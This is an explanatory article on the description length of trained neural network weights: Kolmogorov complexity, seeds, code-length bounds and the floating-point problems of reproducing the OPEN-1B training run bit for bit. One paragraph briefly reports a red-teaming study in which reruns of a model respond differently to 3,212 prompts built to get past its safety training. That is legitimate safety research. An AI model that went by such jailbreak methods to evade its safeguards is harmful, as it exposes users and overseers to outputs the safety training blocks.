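# Describing trained neural network weights by random seed, training data and training code

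## Programs, descriptions and trained weights

A neural network is a function built from simple arithmetic, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A training program sets the weights by running the network on examples, measuring the error, and adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, repeating this many thousands of times. Someone who wants to give another person an exact copy of the trained network can send the file of final weights, or send the training code, training data and random seed so that the recipient can run the program again. Both are descriptions of the same network. A description length is the number of bits in a code from which the recipient can recover the object exactly, and the two lengths can differ enormously.

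*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) documents a language model for which both descriptions are public. The model has 1.61 billion weights of 16 bits each, so the file is about 25.8 billion bits, or 3.2 gigabytes. The seed is 42, and the training data are 400 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of public text and code. A training program of a few thousand lines takes up a few hundred kilobytes. If the recipient already has the data, a description roughly a ten-thousandth of the file's length is enough to recreate the file. It therefore seems odd to call the weights complex, but it is also odd to call them simple, because the known way of producing them from the seed, data and code took 48 processors about four weeks.

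AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, was given no training data, such as human games, and learned chess by playing against itself. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that the rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both short, while the trained weights take up megabytes and let AlphaZero play better than any person. Standard measures of information seem to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues think this is plainly wrong, and they trace the problem to the unlimited computing time that those measures allow.

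### What a training run consists of

The program first defines the architecture, which is the formula with its weights left blank. OPEN-1B's architecture has 24 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The program then fills in the initial weights, which for OPEN-1B are random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.02, cut off at two standard deviations. Next, it needs data in a definite order. OPEN-1B's code shuffles the documents, joins them end to end and slices the result into windows of about 4,100 tokens. Each training step uses between 768 and 2,304 of these windows.

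Training applies an update rule to the model at each step. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) writes this rule as P<sub>t+1</sub> = G(P<sub>t</sub>, X<sub>t</sub>), where P<sub>t</sub> is the model at step t, X<sub>t</sub> is the batch of data for that step, and G is a fixed procedure such as gradient descent. OPEN-1B applies its rule 80,957 times, using AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that keeps two running averages for every weight. Every 100 steps the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state. Resuming from a checkpoint requires the weights, the running averages and the position in the data.

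Below, w stands for the final weights, N for the number of weights, D for the training data in the order used, A for the training code with all its settings (including the architecture and update rule), and s for the seed.

### What the seed does

Training requires many random-looking numbers, which computers usually make with a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that expands a short seed into a long sequence. Under cryptographers' strict definition, a generator turns k bits into n bits, with n larger than k, and it is good if no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some power of k) can tell its output from true coin flips with more than a negligible advantage.

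According to Finzi and colleagues, the machine-learning library JAX produces its random numbers by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. The value at position i depends only on the seed and i, so a program can compute the millionth number without computing the ones before it. OPEN-1B's initial weights come from a counter-based generator of this general kind.

The seed, 42, is six digits long in binary (101010). From this seed and some fixed code, the program computes 1.61 billion starting weights and the order of the corpus's documents, of which there are about 332 million. Writing out an arbitrary order for that many documents takes roughly 8.9 billion bits (the base-2 logarithm of 332 million factorial). Because the shuffle is pseudorandom, its order adds almost nothing to the description once the recipient has the corpus, the code and the seed.

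In principle, a seed can replace training. A program could draw complete sets of weights from a random number generator until one set classifies every training example correctly. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) observes that the seed and the number of draws are then an efficient description of the result. If one draw in 2<sup>1000</sup> succeeds, the number of the successful draw has about a thousand binary digits. About a thousand bits, plus the seed, the training examples and a short program, therefore specify the weights, whether there are a million of them or a billion. The description is valid even though no computer could finish the search.

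### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity takes this attitude to its limit. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts, with no limit on running time. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of ten thousand 1s, which a one-line loop prints. A program for the first n binary digits of π is nearly as short, since it needs only fixed code and the number n, which takes on the order of log n bits.

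Most strings cannot be printed by a program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits but fewer than 2<sup>n−k</sup> programs shorter than n − k bits, so less than a fraction 2<sup>−k</sup> of the strings can have one. For example, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened this way by more than ten bits. A string produced by coin flips is therefore almost always about as complex as it is long. OPEN-1B's initial weights look like coin flips too, but they are a rare exception because a short program and the number 42 are enough to print them all.

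The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input, where y does not count toward the length. For a recipient who already has the training data D, the right quantity is K(w|D), which measures only the additional information needed to produce the weights w.

The definition does not specify a programming language, and a program may be shorter in one language than in another, but the difference is bounded. A compiler written in Lisp that translates Java, followed by the shortest Java program for x, forms a Lisp description of x. The Lisp complexity of x can therefore exceed its Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler. The same argument works in reverse, so for any two general-purpose languages |K<sub>1</sub>(x) − K<sub>2</sub>(x)| ≤ C, where C depends on the languages and not on x.

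How much this matters depends on the size of x. If the compiler takes up a megabyte, C is about 8 million bits. That is too large for any claim about a thousand-bit string to be informative, and Grünwald and Vitányi warn that an exact value of K for a single object means little. But C is only 0.03 percent of the 25.8 billion bits in OPEN-1B's weights.

No program can compute K. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first whose complexity is at least m. This program would need a fixed number of bits, c, for its instructions and about 2 log<sub>2</sub> m bits to write down m, which is about 60 bits when m is a billion. For large enough m, the total is less than m, so the program would be a description of the string shorter than the string's complexity, which contradicts the definition of K.

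Upper bounds on the length of the shortest program that prints x are easy to get. The length of any program that prints x is one. In practice, a file compressor also gives one, provided that the count includes the decompressor. Running all short programs in parallel and keeping the shortest that has printed x so far can only improve the bound. But some programs run forever, and no general test can identify them all, so we can never be sure that the bound is final.

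Lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), are much harder to prove than upper bounds. Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system of mathematics has some constant L such that no proof in the system establishes K(x) > L for any particular x. Finzi and colleagues estimate that L is often no more than a few thousand on typical machines. So although nearly all long strings are complex, nobody can prove that a given multi-gigabyte weight file has no description of a few kilobytes. Figures for the complexity of a trained network are therefore upper bounds or estimates, and a large one may reflect only a poor choice of encoding.

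Deterministic computation adds little to K. If a program f turns x into f(x), then K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + a constant, because running a program for x and then f prints f(x). The seed bound, K(w) ≤ K(D) + K(A) + K(s) + a constant, applies this inequality to a training run. The architecture specifies how to compute outputs from weights, so a description of the weights and the architecture also describes the function the network computes.

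### Joint descriptions and shared information

Two objects may overlap, and then a joint description can be shorter than two separate ones. The chain rule makes this exact:

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x), up to small terms.

The chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity states that the shortest program for a pair (x, y) is about as long as the shortest program for x plus the shortest program that turns x into y. The shortest program for the pair cannot be much longer than this, because running those two programs in sequence prints the pair. Proving that no joint program is substantially shorter is hard. Grünwald and Vitányi note that the equality holds up to a constant if the second program is given the shortest program for x, and up to logarithmic terms if it is given x itself. For objects of tens of billions of bits, the base-2 logarithm of the length is about 35.

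The information that y contains about x is K(x) − K(x|y), the number of bits by which having y as input shortens the shortest program for x. By the chain rule, this equals the information that x contains about y, again up to a logarithmic term, a result that *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) credits to Leonid Levin and Andrey Kolmogorov. For example, let x be 1,000 coin flips, and let y be the first 600 of them followed by 400 new ones. Ignoring small terms, K(x) and K(y) are both 1,000, K(x|y) is 400, and the pair has complexity 1,400, so x and y share 600 bits of information.

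If x is the weights w and y is the training data D, then K(w) − K(w|D) is the amount of information the training data contain about the weights. By symmetry, it is also the amount the weights contain about the training data. It counts all shared bits equally, whether they encode rules of grammar or somebody's telephone number.

### From predicted probabilities to bits

K cannot be computed, but a trained language model provides a practical way to get code lengths. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually follows had probability p, a suitable code uses log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits for it. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten.

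Arithmetic coding is one method that achieves this. Suppose the vocabulary has eight words, and the model gives the four words of a message probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the eight words in proportion to their predicted probabilities and keeps the piece that belongs to the first word. The sender then divides that piece using the model's next predictions, and repeats this for each remaining word. After four words the interval has width 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/128, and about seven binary digits are enough to specify a point inside it. The receiver runs the same model and makes the same divisions to recover the words. The message takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 bits, compared with 12 without a model, at three bits per word. Blier and Ollivier note in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) that rounding adds at most one bit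 to the whole sequence, however long it is.

They also note that this code length is exactly the cross-entropy loss, which classifiers and language models are trained to reduce. Training software usually computes the loss with natural logarithms, which give it in nats, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. The table makes this conversion for OPEN-1B's loss on held-out text, which the model never trained on. The first row gives the code length of a token when all 128,256 tokens are equally likely.

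| Point in training | Loss (nats per token) | Code length (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess, no model | 11.76 | 16.97 |
| First held-out measurement | 6.59 | 9.51 |
| 10 billion tokens | 3.09 | 4.46 |
| 100 billion tokens | 2.70 | 3.90 |
| 400 billion tokens | 2.58 | 3.72 |

The first 10 billion tokens of training reduced the loss by more than 12 bits from that of a uniform guess, while the last 300 billion reduced it by less than 0.2 bits.

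These code lengths assume that the receiver already has the model. A receiver without it also needs the model or a way to build it, so Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, add the complexity of the learning algorithm before they treat such a code as an upper bound on K(D). The simplest arrangement, a two-part code, sends the model first and then the data. In another, the sender and receiver start from the same untrained network, and the sender encodes each batch using the current network just before both train on it. The total code length is then the area under the training loss curve, as Qiu and colleagues put it, because the curve's height is measured in bits per token and its width in tokens.

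## The bound on the weights, term by term

The seed bound, K(w) ≤ K(D) + K(A) + K(s) + a constant, holds because a program of that length prints the weights w. The program consists of a short driver followed by the shortest programs that print the training data D, the training code A and the seed s. The driver runs these three programs, starts A on D with seed s, and prints the weights when training stops. K(w) cannot exceed the length of the whole program, which is K(D) + K(A) + K(s) plus the length of the driver. The driver is the same for every training run, so its length is the constant. The program describes w only if the run is deterministic, since differences in rounding between two processors are enough to make it print other weights.

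### Marking where each part ends

The driver has to detect where the program for D stops and the program for A begins. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, define K using only self-delimiting programs, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid one. A machine reading from left to right can therefore detect the end of each program without a separate marker. Joining the programs takes no extra bits because K(D), K(A) and K(s) already include the bits needed to make each program self-delimiting.

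Ordinary files are not self-delimiting, and making them so takes extra bits. A sender could write n ones, then a zero, then the n-bit file, which takes 2n + 1 bits. Encoding only the file's length this way, and then sending the file as it is, takes far fewer. The length of a million-bit file has 20 binary digits, so the header takes 41 bits. For a trillion-bit dataset it takes 81. In general, an n-bit file takes about n + 2 log<sub>2</sub> n + 1 bits.

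Anyone can therefore compute a version of the seed bound by adding up the sizes of the compressed dataset, the zipped code, the decompressor, the seed and a few short headers. The same reasoning gives a bound from the weight file alone. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021) states it for any n-bit string x: K(x) ≤ n + 2 log<sub>2</sub> n + c. For OPEN-1B, this is 25.8 billion bits plus 69 bits plus the constant c. If the data, code and seed add up to more than that, the seed bound is still true but useless, because the weight file gives a lower one.

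The sum can also count the same information twice. Suppose A includes a vocabulary of word pieces built from the text in D. A program that has the text can rebuild the vocabulary. The seed bound therefore has a tighter form, K(w) ≤ K(D, A, s) + a constant. The sum bound follows from this one because K(x, y) ≤ K(x) + K(y) + a constant, a standard property listed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

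### Checkpoints along the way

To get the weights after step t instead of the final ones, the program needs t and an instruction to stop there. Encoding t in self-delimiting form takes about log<sub>2</sub> t + 2 log<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> t bits. OPEN-1B trained for 80,957 steps, so about 25 bits can identify any of its intermediate models. A receiver who already knows the total number of steps needs only 17 bits.

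A program that prints the weights after every step does not need t. Its output is 80,957 files of 25.8 billion bits each, about 260 terabytes in total. The bound on the whole series is still slightly lower than the bound on a single file from the middle, because a program that prints only that file must also specify which one it is.

The program for an early checkpoint needs only the data used so far, so the data term grows with each new batch. Qiu and colleagues note that a network with billions of weights must be highly compressible if it has trained on only a few examples, although its weights will typically be neither sparse (mostly zero) nor low-rank (combinations of a few patterns). OPEN-1B's largest batches hold about 9.4 million tokens, which take about 160 million bits at 17 bits per token. After one step on a batch of that size, the weights can be described in about 160 million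 bits plus the code and seed, which is less than one percent of the weight file, even if the step changed every weight.

### What remains when the data are given

For a recipient who already has D, A and s, the driver is all that is missing, so K(w|D, A, s) is at most a constant, however many weights there are. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks*, write this as K(M|D) = 0 for a model M, taking the initial model and the training procedure as given. A recipient who has only the data also needs the code and the seed:

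K(w|D) ≤ K(A) + K(s) + a constant.

Subtracting both sides from K(w) gives a lower limit on the information that the data contain about the weights:

K(w) − K(w|D) ≥ K(w) − K(A) − K(s) − a constant.

Suppose that OPEN-1B's weights have a complexity of 10 billion bits and that the code, seed and constant add up to 10 million bits. Then at least 99.9 percent of the information in the weights is information about the training data. By the symmetry of information, having the weights would also shorten the description of the training data by nearly 10 billion bits. This conclusion holds only if w is much more complex than the code and seed, and nobody can prove that its complexity is anywhere near 10 billion bits. The conclusion fails for AlphaZero because its D is empty, so its weights cannot be more complex than its code and seed, apart from the constant.

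Information about the data in the weights need not make the network useful. If the training code encrypted a random-looking part of D with a fixed key and stored the result as the weights w, nearly all the information in w would be about D, but the network would be useless.

The information the weights can contain about anything outside the training set is also limited. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that applying a computable function f to x cannot raise the information x contains about another object y by more than K(f) plus a constant. If x is the training data, f the training run, and y a collection of documents outside the training set, then the weights contain at most K(A) + K(s) bits more information about those documents than the training data does, up to the constant. A trained network may still be far more useful than the raw data for predicting the documents, because K does not measure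 the computation needed to extract the information.

### How long the seed and code are

In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the function *torch.manual_seed* sets the seed. It accepts 64-bit integers and converts negative ones to positive ones, so there are at most 2<sup>64</sup> different seeds, and the seed term is at most 64 bits. A file of OPEN-1B's initial weights would be about 400 million times as long.

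Only someone who has the seed or can search for it gets this saving. Finzi and colleagues consider an observer who doesn't know the seed and is limited to polynomial time. They prove that, for this observer, n bits from a good generator contain at least n − 2 − nε bits of apparent randomness, where ε is the largest advantage any such observer has in telling the bits from coin flips. A recipient with the seed can reproduce the bits by running the generator, which takes no longer than it did the first time.

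A seed can also carry information if somebody chose it. If a laboratory trains with 1,000 seeds and keeps the network with the best test score, s can carry up to ten bits about the test set. The random search in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* is the extreme case. If a fraction P of random draws fit the training data, the index of the first successful draw takes at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/P) + 10 bits to write down, with more than 99.9 percent probability.

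The code term is larger than the seed term but still small. In *microgpt*, Karpathy fits the whole procedure for training and running a small GPT-style language model into 200 lines of Python, and writes that "Everything else is just efficiency." At 50 characters per line, the script is ten kilobytes, or 80,000 bits. It imports only three modules from Python's standard library and fixes the random seed, according to *microgpt.py*, an annotated copy of the script.

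Those ten kilobytes do not include the Python interpreter, and OPEN-1B's few hundred kilobytes of code do not include the numerical libraries that perform most of the computation. One can count such software as part of A or as part of the machine that runs the description. The second choice moves the software's length into the constant. Either choice is legitimate if it applies to every network in a comparison. The software must also be independent of the run, because a library that contained the trained weights would make any network look simple.

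The *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks compressors by the compressed size of a billion-byte file of Wikipedia text plus the size of the zipped decompressor. In *NNCP*, Bellard reports 106,632,363 bytes for the text and 628,955 for the program, so the code is about 5 million bits, or 0.6 percent of the total. NNCP trains a Transformer, the type of network used in most language models, while it decompresses, so the 107 megabytes are enough to reproduce the trained network as well as the text. The large model in *NNCP v2*, an earlier release, has 187 million weights, which would take 374 megabytes at 16 bits each. A 107-megabyte description of a network that size would be less than a third as long as the weight file.

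### Randomness that nobody recorded

All of this assumes that somebody recorded the seed. If the training program takes its random numbers from a physical source, such as electrical noise, and nobody records them, D and A no longer determine w. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld (1990) analyzed this case in *Chaitin-Kolmogorov Complexity and Generalization in Neural Networks* and argued that the added randomness makes networks generalize worse to new examples.

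They contrast such networks with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which does not have this problem. It stores the training examples and labels a new point according to the labels of the closest stored points. Anyone with the program and the training data can build an identical classifier, so its complexity cannot exceed that of the data plus the program.

The exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, shows why a neural network usually needs random initial weights. A network needs hidden units (units between the input and the output) to compute this function. If all its weights start at zero, it outputs 1/2 for all four inputs and training stalls. Small random weights move it away from this point, toward a boundary that handles some of the four inputs better than others. The data and code don't determine which inputs those are, so someone who wants to rebuild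 this particular network also needs to know which boundary it moved toward.

Larger networks involve many more such choices. Chance affects which training examples a network gets wrong if it cannot fit them all, and what it does with other inputs if many functions fit the examples equally well. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld imagine a learner that computes the parity of 32-bit inputs (whether the number of 1s is odd) but makes 10,000 exceptions. The parity rule takes a few words to describe, but the list of exceptions takes about 200,000 bits if chance picked them from the 4.3 billion possible inputs.

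Their bound adds a term for this. Let f be the function that the trained network computes, and let H(f|D) be its entropy given the data, which is the average of log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) over the possible outcomes, where p is each outcome's probability. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of two bits. In the notation used here, the bound is

average of K(f) ≤ K(D) + K(A) + H(f|D) + a constant.

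Grünwald and Vitányi prove both this bound and a matching lower limit. For any probability distribution that a program can compute, the average complexity of an outcome is at least the entropy, and at most the entropy plus the complexity of the distribution. Here a program with D and A can compute the distribution by running training on every possible sequence of coin flips, so the distribution's complexity is at most K(D) + K(A) plus a constant. The lower limit means that no encoding can eliminate the bits needed to describe unrecorded randomness. This limit also holds for nearly every individual outcome. Gács shows that the chance of an outcome being more than k bits simpler than log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) is below 2<sup>−k</sup>.

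The entropy of the weights can be much larger than the entropy of the function. *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) observes that random initial weights make the model complex, but not necessarily the function it computes. It also points out that a program that reshuffles its data before every pass uses more random bits the longer it runs. For a corpus the size of OPEN-1B's, each truly random shuffle would use about 8.9 billion bits. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld note that the randomness fed into training limits the entropy of f, but this limit can be arbitrarily large.

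These extra bits contain almost no information about the world. Grünwald and Vitányi also show that the probability that a randomized computation increases the information about some fixed object by d bits is at most a constant times 2<sup>−d</sup>. A run with a billion coin flips could make the weights a billion bits more complex, but would almost never add more than a few bits of information about the test set.

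Storing a seed nearly eliminates the entropy term. With D and A fixed, a 64-bit seed allows at most 2<sup>64</sup> outcomes, so the entropy is at most 64 bits. If the parity learner had used a seeded generator, its list of exceptions would add at most 64 bits to the data and code, instead of 200,000. Recording all the coin flips from a physical source would also make the run reproducible, but the seed bound would then include the full length of that record instead of the length of s.

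### Averaging over the random outcomes

We could also remove the entropy term without a seed if we trained infinitely many networks on the same data, each with its own random numbers, and averaged their outputs for every input. The average depends only on D and A, so its complexity is at most K(D) + K(A) plus the length of an instruction to repeat the training and average the results. As with the series of checkpoints, the whole collection can be simpler than one of its members.

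Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld predict that the average will generalize better than a single network when their bounds are tight and the entropy is larger than the length of that instruction. They contrast this with predictions from the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is finite for a single perceptron, a network with one layer of weights, but infinite for averages of perceptrons, which would ordinarily suggest that the averages generalize worse.

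The test of the prediction used 20 trained networks, three of which were lost to a disk failure. Each network had two inputs, 20 hidden units and one output, with initial weights chosen uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to tell whether a point lay to the right or left of a vertical line. All the networks trained on the same 200 points. Ten percent of the labels were flipped at random, and random noise then shifted the points slightly.

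| Classifier | Errors on 200 training points | Errors on 1,000 test points |
|---|---|---|
| 17 networks, mean | 6.1 | 223 |
| 17 networks, range | 3–13 | 205–254 |
| Average of the 17 networks | 4 | 200 |
| Network without hidden units | 31 | 169 |
| The true dividing line | not reported | 170 |

The true dividing line gets 17 percent of the test points wrong because of the noise, so it should miss about 34 of 200 training points. The 17 networks missed only six on average, so they had fitted much of the noise. Averaging them removed 23 of their 53 excess test errors. The network without hidden units, which can only draw a straight line, had no excess errors.

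The experiment is good evidence that averaging helps, but weak evidence that it helps by lowering complexity. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld measured errors, not description lengths, and the improvement has a simpler explanation. For squared error, the mean error of the individual networks equals the error of their average plus the variance of their outputs around it. So whenever the networks disagree, their average has a lower error than the mean of their individual errors. On the test points, the mean squared error fell from 0.214 to 0.160, and the difference is this variance.

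The bounds were probably not tight either. At 32 bits per number, the 200 training points take about 13,000 bits, while the 81 weights and biases of one network take about 2,600. Unless a short program generated the points, the weight file is much shorter than a description by data and code. The 17 networks together take about 44,000 bits, so a finite average is not automatically simpler than its members, and the argument applies exactly only to the infinite average.

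A more basic difficulty is that the average may have no advantage in Kolmogorov complexity. If the 17 networks got their initial weights from a generator with a short seed, the entropy term was at most a few dozen bits, and the instruction to repeat and average could easily be longer. The average would still make just as many errors as if the initial weights had come from a physical source of randomness. Qiu and colleagues later measured code lengths for averaged networks, using a code that does not have to reproduce the original training data. At equal loss, larger ensembles compressed to smaller sizes despite having more weights.

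## What must be fixed to reproduce a training run exactly

The seed bound applies to the exact weights w, so a rerun that ends with slightly different weights does not establish it for the original network. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the data, code and settings of its OLMo language models. It later repeated the first 37,000 steps of its OLMo 2 1B run, from the same starting weights, to save more checkpoints. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, the new checkpoints differ from the originals because the training environment is nondeterministic.

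The difference can change how a model behaves. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) twice retrained a model with a billion weights from its original seed, data and code, but on their own processors. The reruns' initial weights matched the original's bit for bit. The researchers then gave the original and the reruns the same safety training and tested them on 3,212 prompts designed to get around it. The reruns and the original agreed barely more on which prompts to refuse than models trained from different seeds did.

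### Rounding and the order of addition

Training programs use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two that sets the scale. The usual 32-bit format has 24 significant digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2<sup>24</sup>, or 16,777,216, but only the even ones just above that. The computer rounds the result of each addition to the nearest number it can represent, and a tie goes to the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0. The sum of the same three numbers then depends on which two it adds first:

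(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216 + 1 = 16,777,216

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,216 + 2 = 16,777,218

In the first line, rounding removes each 1 as soon as it is added. The 16-bit format of OPEN-1B's weights has only eight significant binary digits, so adding 1 to 256 in that format still gives 256.

Training consists largely of long sums, which graphics processors (GPUs) compute in parallel. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of addition. Each thread adds its own values, a group of threads combines its partial sums, and the groups combine theirs through shared memory. Changing the number of threads, or the number of values per thread, changes which numbers are added together first.

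The order of additions can also vary between runs on the same GPU. Some GPU programs use atomic additions, in which threads add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Other software times several versions of an operation and keeps the fastest, so a small fluctuation in timing can lead it to choose a version that adds in a different order.

Training on many GPUs splits the sums further. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, give the example of models whose many subnetworks, called experts, are spread over several GPUs. Each GPU usually adds the outputs of its own experts in 32 bits and rounds the total to 16 bits before sending it on. The number of GPUs therefore determines which partial sums are rounded to 16 bits.

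Two machines can produce different results even if they add in the same order. Many processors can compute a × b + c in a single instruction, called a fused multiply-add, that rounds once. Others round the product first and then the sum. With three significant decimal digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 is 0.0001 with one rounding, because the exact product is 1.0201. With two roundings, the product becomes 1.02 and the answer is 0. The method a compiler uses varies with the hardware.

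Chips also give different results for numbers very close to zero. Below about 10<sup>−38</sup>, the 32-bit format has only subnormal numbers, which have fewer significant digits and are slow to compute with. Donaghy and colleagues point out that Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and CPUs keep them by default.

### Random numbers and data order

A seed determines the random numbers only for a particular generator. The same seed gives different sequences on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, and on the NVIDIA GPU the sequence also depends on how the software divides the work among threads. OPEN-1B's counter-based generator produces the same sequence on all these devices.

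The order of the data often depends on the size of the cluster. In data-parallel training, each worker processes part of every batch. Ordinary data loaders give each worker its own random generator and its own share of the files, so 24 workers form different batches than 48 workers would. The published documents alone then do not determine D, the data in the order used.

OPEN-1B's code first defines a single sequence of text windows, W<sub>0</sub>, W<sub>1</sub>, W<sub>2</sub> and so on. If there are R workers, window m goes to the worker whose number is the remainder when m is divided by R. Changing R changes which worker loads a window but not the sequence. Three random generators produce the sequence. One chooses the source of the next document, such as web pages or code, another orders the files within each source, and the third orders the documents within each file. The seeds for the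 last two come partly from a cryptographic hash of the source's name. Python's built-in hash would not work because it can give a different value each time the program starts.

### Deterministic and bitwise reproducible runs

A training run is deterministic if it gives the same weights each time on the same machine and software, and bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same weights, bit for bit, on different hardware. The deterministic modes of machine-learning libraries provide only determinism, and only under certain conditions. According to Yang and colleagues, PyTorch's mode uses deterministic operations where they exist and stops with an error where they don't, and its guarantee covers only one release on one platform. Intel's oneMKL mathematics library repeats its results only if the executable, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads stay the same.

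*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning experiment in which all five repetitions of a run with the same configuration matched bit for bit. However, switching from NVIDIA's H200 GPU to its B200 could change the generated text from the first training step. Because the model trains on text it has generated itself, a rounding difference that changes one word also changes the training data.

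Developers of large models have built deterministic systems with moderate overhead. Yang and colleagues describe the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library for matrix multiplication, because cuBLAS chooses its method according to the size of the matrices. It also replaced atomic additions with separate buffers, which the software adds in a fixed order. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists an overhead of 2 percent for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library. That mode makes repeated runs of the same configuration agree, but not runs on different numbers of GPUs or different hardware.

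A deterministic run is enough for the seed bound in principle, but the description must include the GPU's arithmetic. Kolmogorov complexity is defined for an abstract machine without a GPU, so the program that prints w must add numbers in the same order as the GPU and round them the same way. The instructions for this can count as part of A or of the constant, like the numerical libraries.

Writing the instructions down may still be difficult, because vendors do not fully disclose how their libraries compute. Yang and colleagues ran experiments to infer the order of operations in cuBLAS's matrix multiplication, then rebuilt it in an open programming language. Their version matched cuBLAS bit for bit on three GPU models, except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS. If the code for a bitwise reproducible run is public, nobody has to infer the order, because the code specifies it.

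### OPEN-1B's auditable run

Gensyn, the company that trained OPEN-1B, wanted outsiders to be able to check that the published data and code produced the published weights. Its RepOps library adds the terms of every sum in the same order on all hardware. It never uses fused multiply-add, and it replaces subnormal numbers with zero everywhere because Apple's GPUs do so. When computing an average, an ordinary processor divides, whereas NVIDIA's software multiplies by a precomputed reciprocal, and the results can differ in the last digit. OPEN-1B's code therefore always multiplies by the reciprocal.

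The run used six servers with eight GPUs each. To audit a training step, a volunteer's computer does the work of the 48 GPUs one at a time and adds their gradients (the directions in which to change the weights) in the same groups as the cluster did. It then compares a hash, or short fingerprint, of the result with the hash Gensyn published for that step. The audit software runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors.

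This reproducibility added substantial overhead. Donaghy and colleagues compared the system with an ordinary PyTorch version of the same architecture and training procedure, on the same servers and without computing hashes.

| Servers | PyTorch (tokens per second) | OPEN-1B's software (tokens per second) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 6.8× |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 6.5× |
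| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 5.8× |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 5.2× |

Computing the hashes added about six seconds to every step, and a typical step in the main part of the run took 28 seconds. OPEN-1B's software does most of its matrix multiplication in 8-bit arithmetic, while the PyTorch version uses 16 bits. A reproducible 16-bit version would have been even slower. After 400 billion tokens, OPEN-1B's loss was about 0.2 nats per token higher than the PyTorch run's. That difference is larger than the 0.12 nats by which OPEN-1B's held-out loss fell over the last 300 billion tokens.

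The audit is far from complete, at least on the published record. The run took 27.8 days of active training on 48 GPUs, so one such GPU working alone would need more than three and a half years to repeat it. Gensyn plans for many volunteers to check different steps, but Donaghy and colleagues report only their own checks. Engineering problems interrupted the run six times, and after each restart from a checkpoint they compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones. Rhyner and colleagues note that no replay on a different number of devices was reported. So the claim that OPEN-1B's seed, data and code determine its weights exactly depends mainly on the design of the software, with direct evidence from a small part of the run.

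The description must also include decisions made during training. OPEN-1B's code skips five steps if the gradient is unusually large, which happened twice. Because A contains this rule, the ten skipped steps add no bits to the description. If an engineer had chosen them by hand, the description would have to list them.

### Sums that do not depend on order

The order of addition doesn't need to be fixed if no addition rounds. CertiSum applies this idea to MXFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits and gives every block of 32 numbers a shared scale. The four bits encode a sign and one of the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The scale is a power of two, so all the products in a sum are whole multiples of a common unit.

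If the absolute values of these multiples add up to less than 2<sup>24</sup>, every partial sum, in any order, fits within the 24 significant digits of the 32-bit format, so no addition rounds. The example with 16,777,216 fails this test, which is why its order matters. Adding up the absolute values for every output would take another matrix multiplication, so CertiSum first tries upper limits that take less computation, such as the sum of the absolute values in one row multiplied by the largest absolute value in the other. If an output fails all the tests, CertiSum recomputes it exactly. It uses exact methods from the start for attention and for most weight gradients, where the tests rarely succeed. On educational web text, 24 digits are enough for 99.2 percent of matrix-multiplication outputs.

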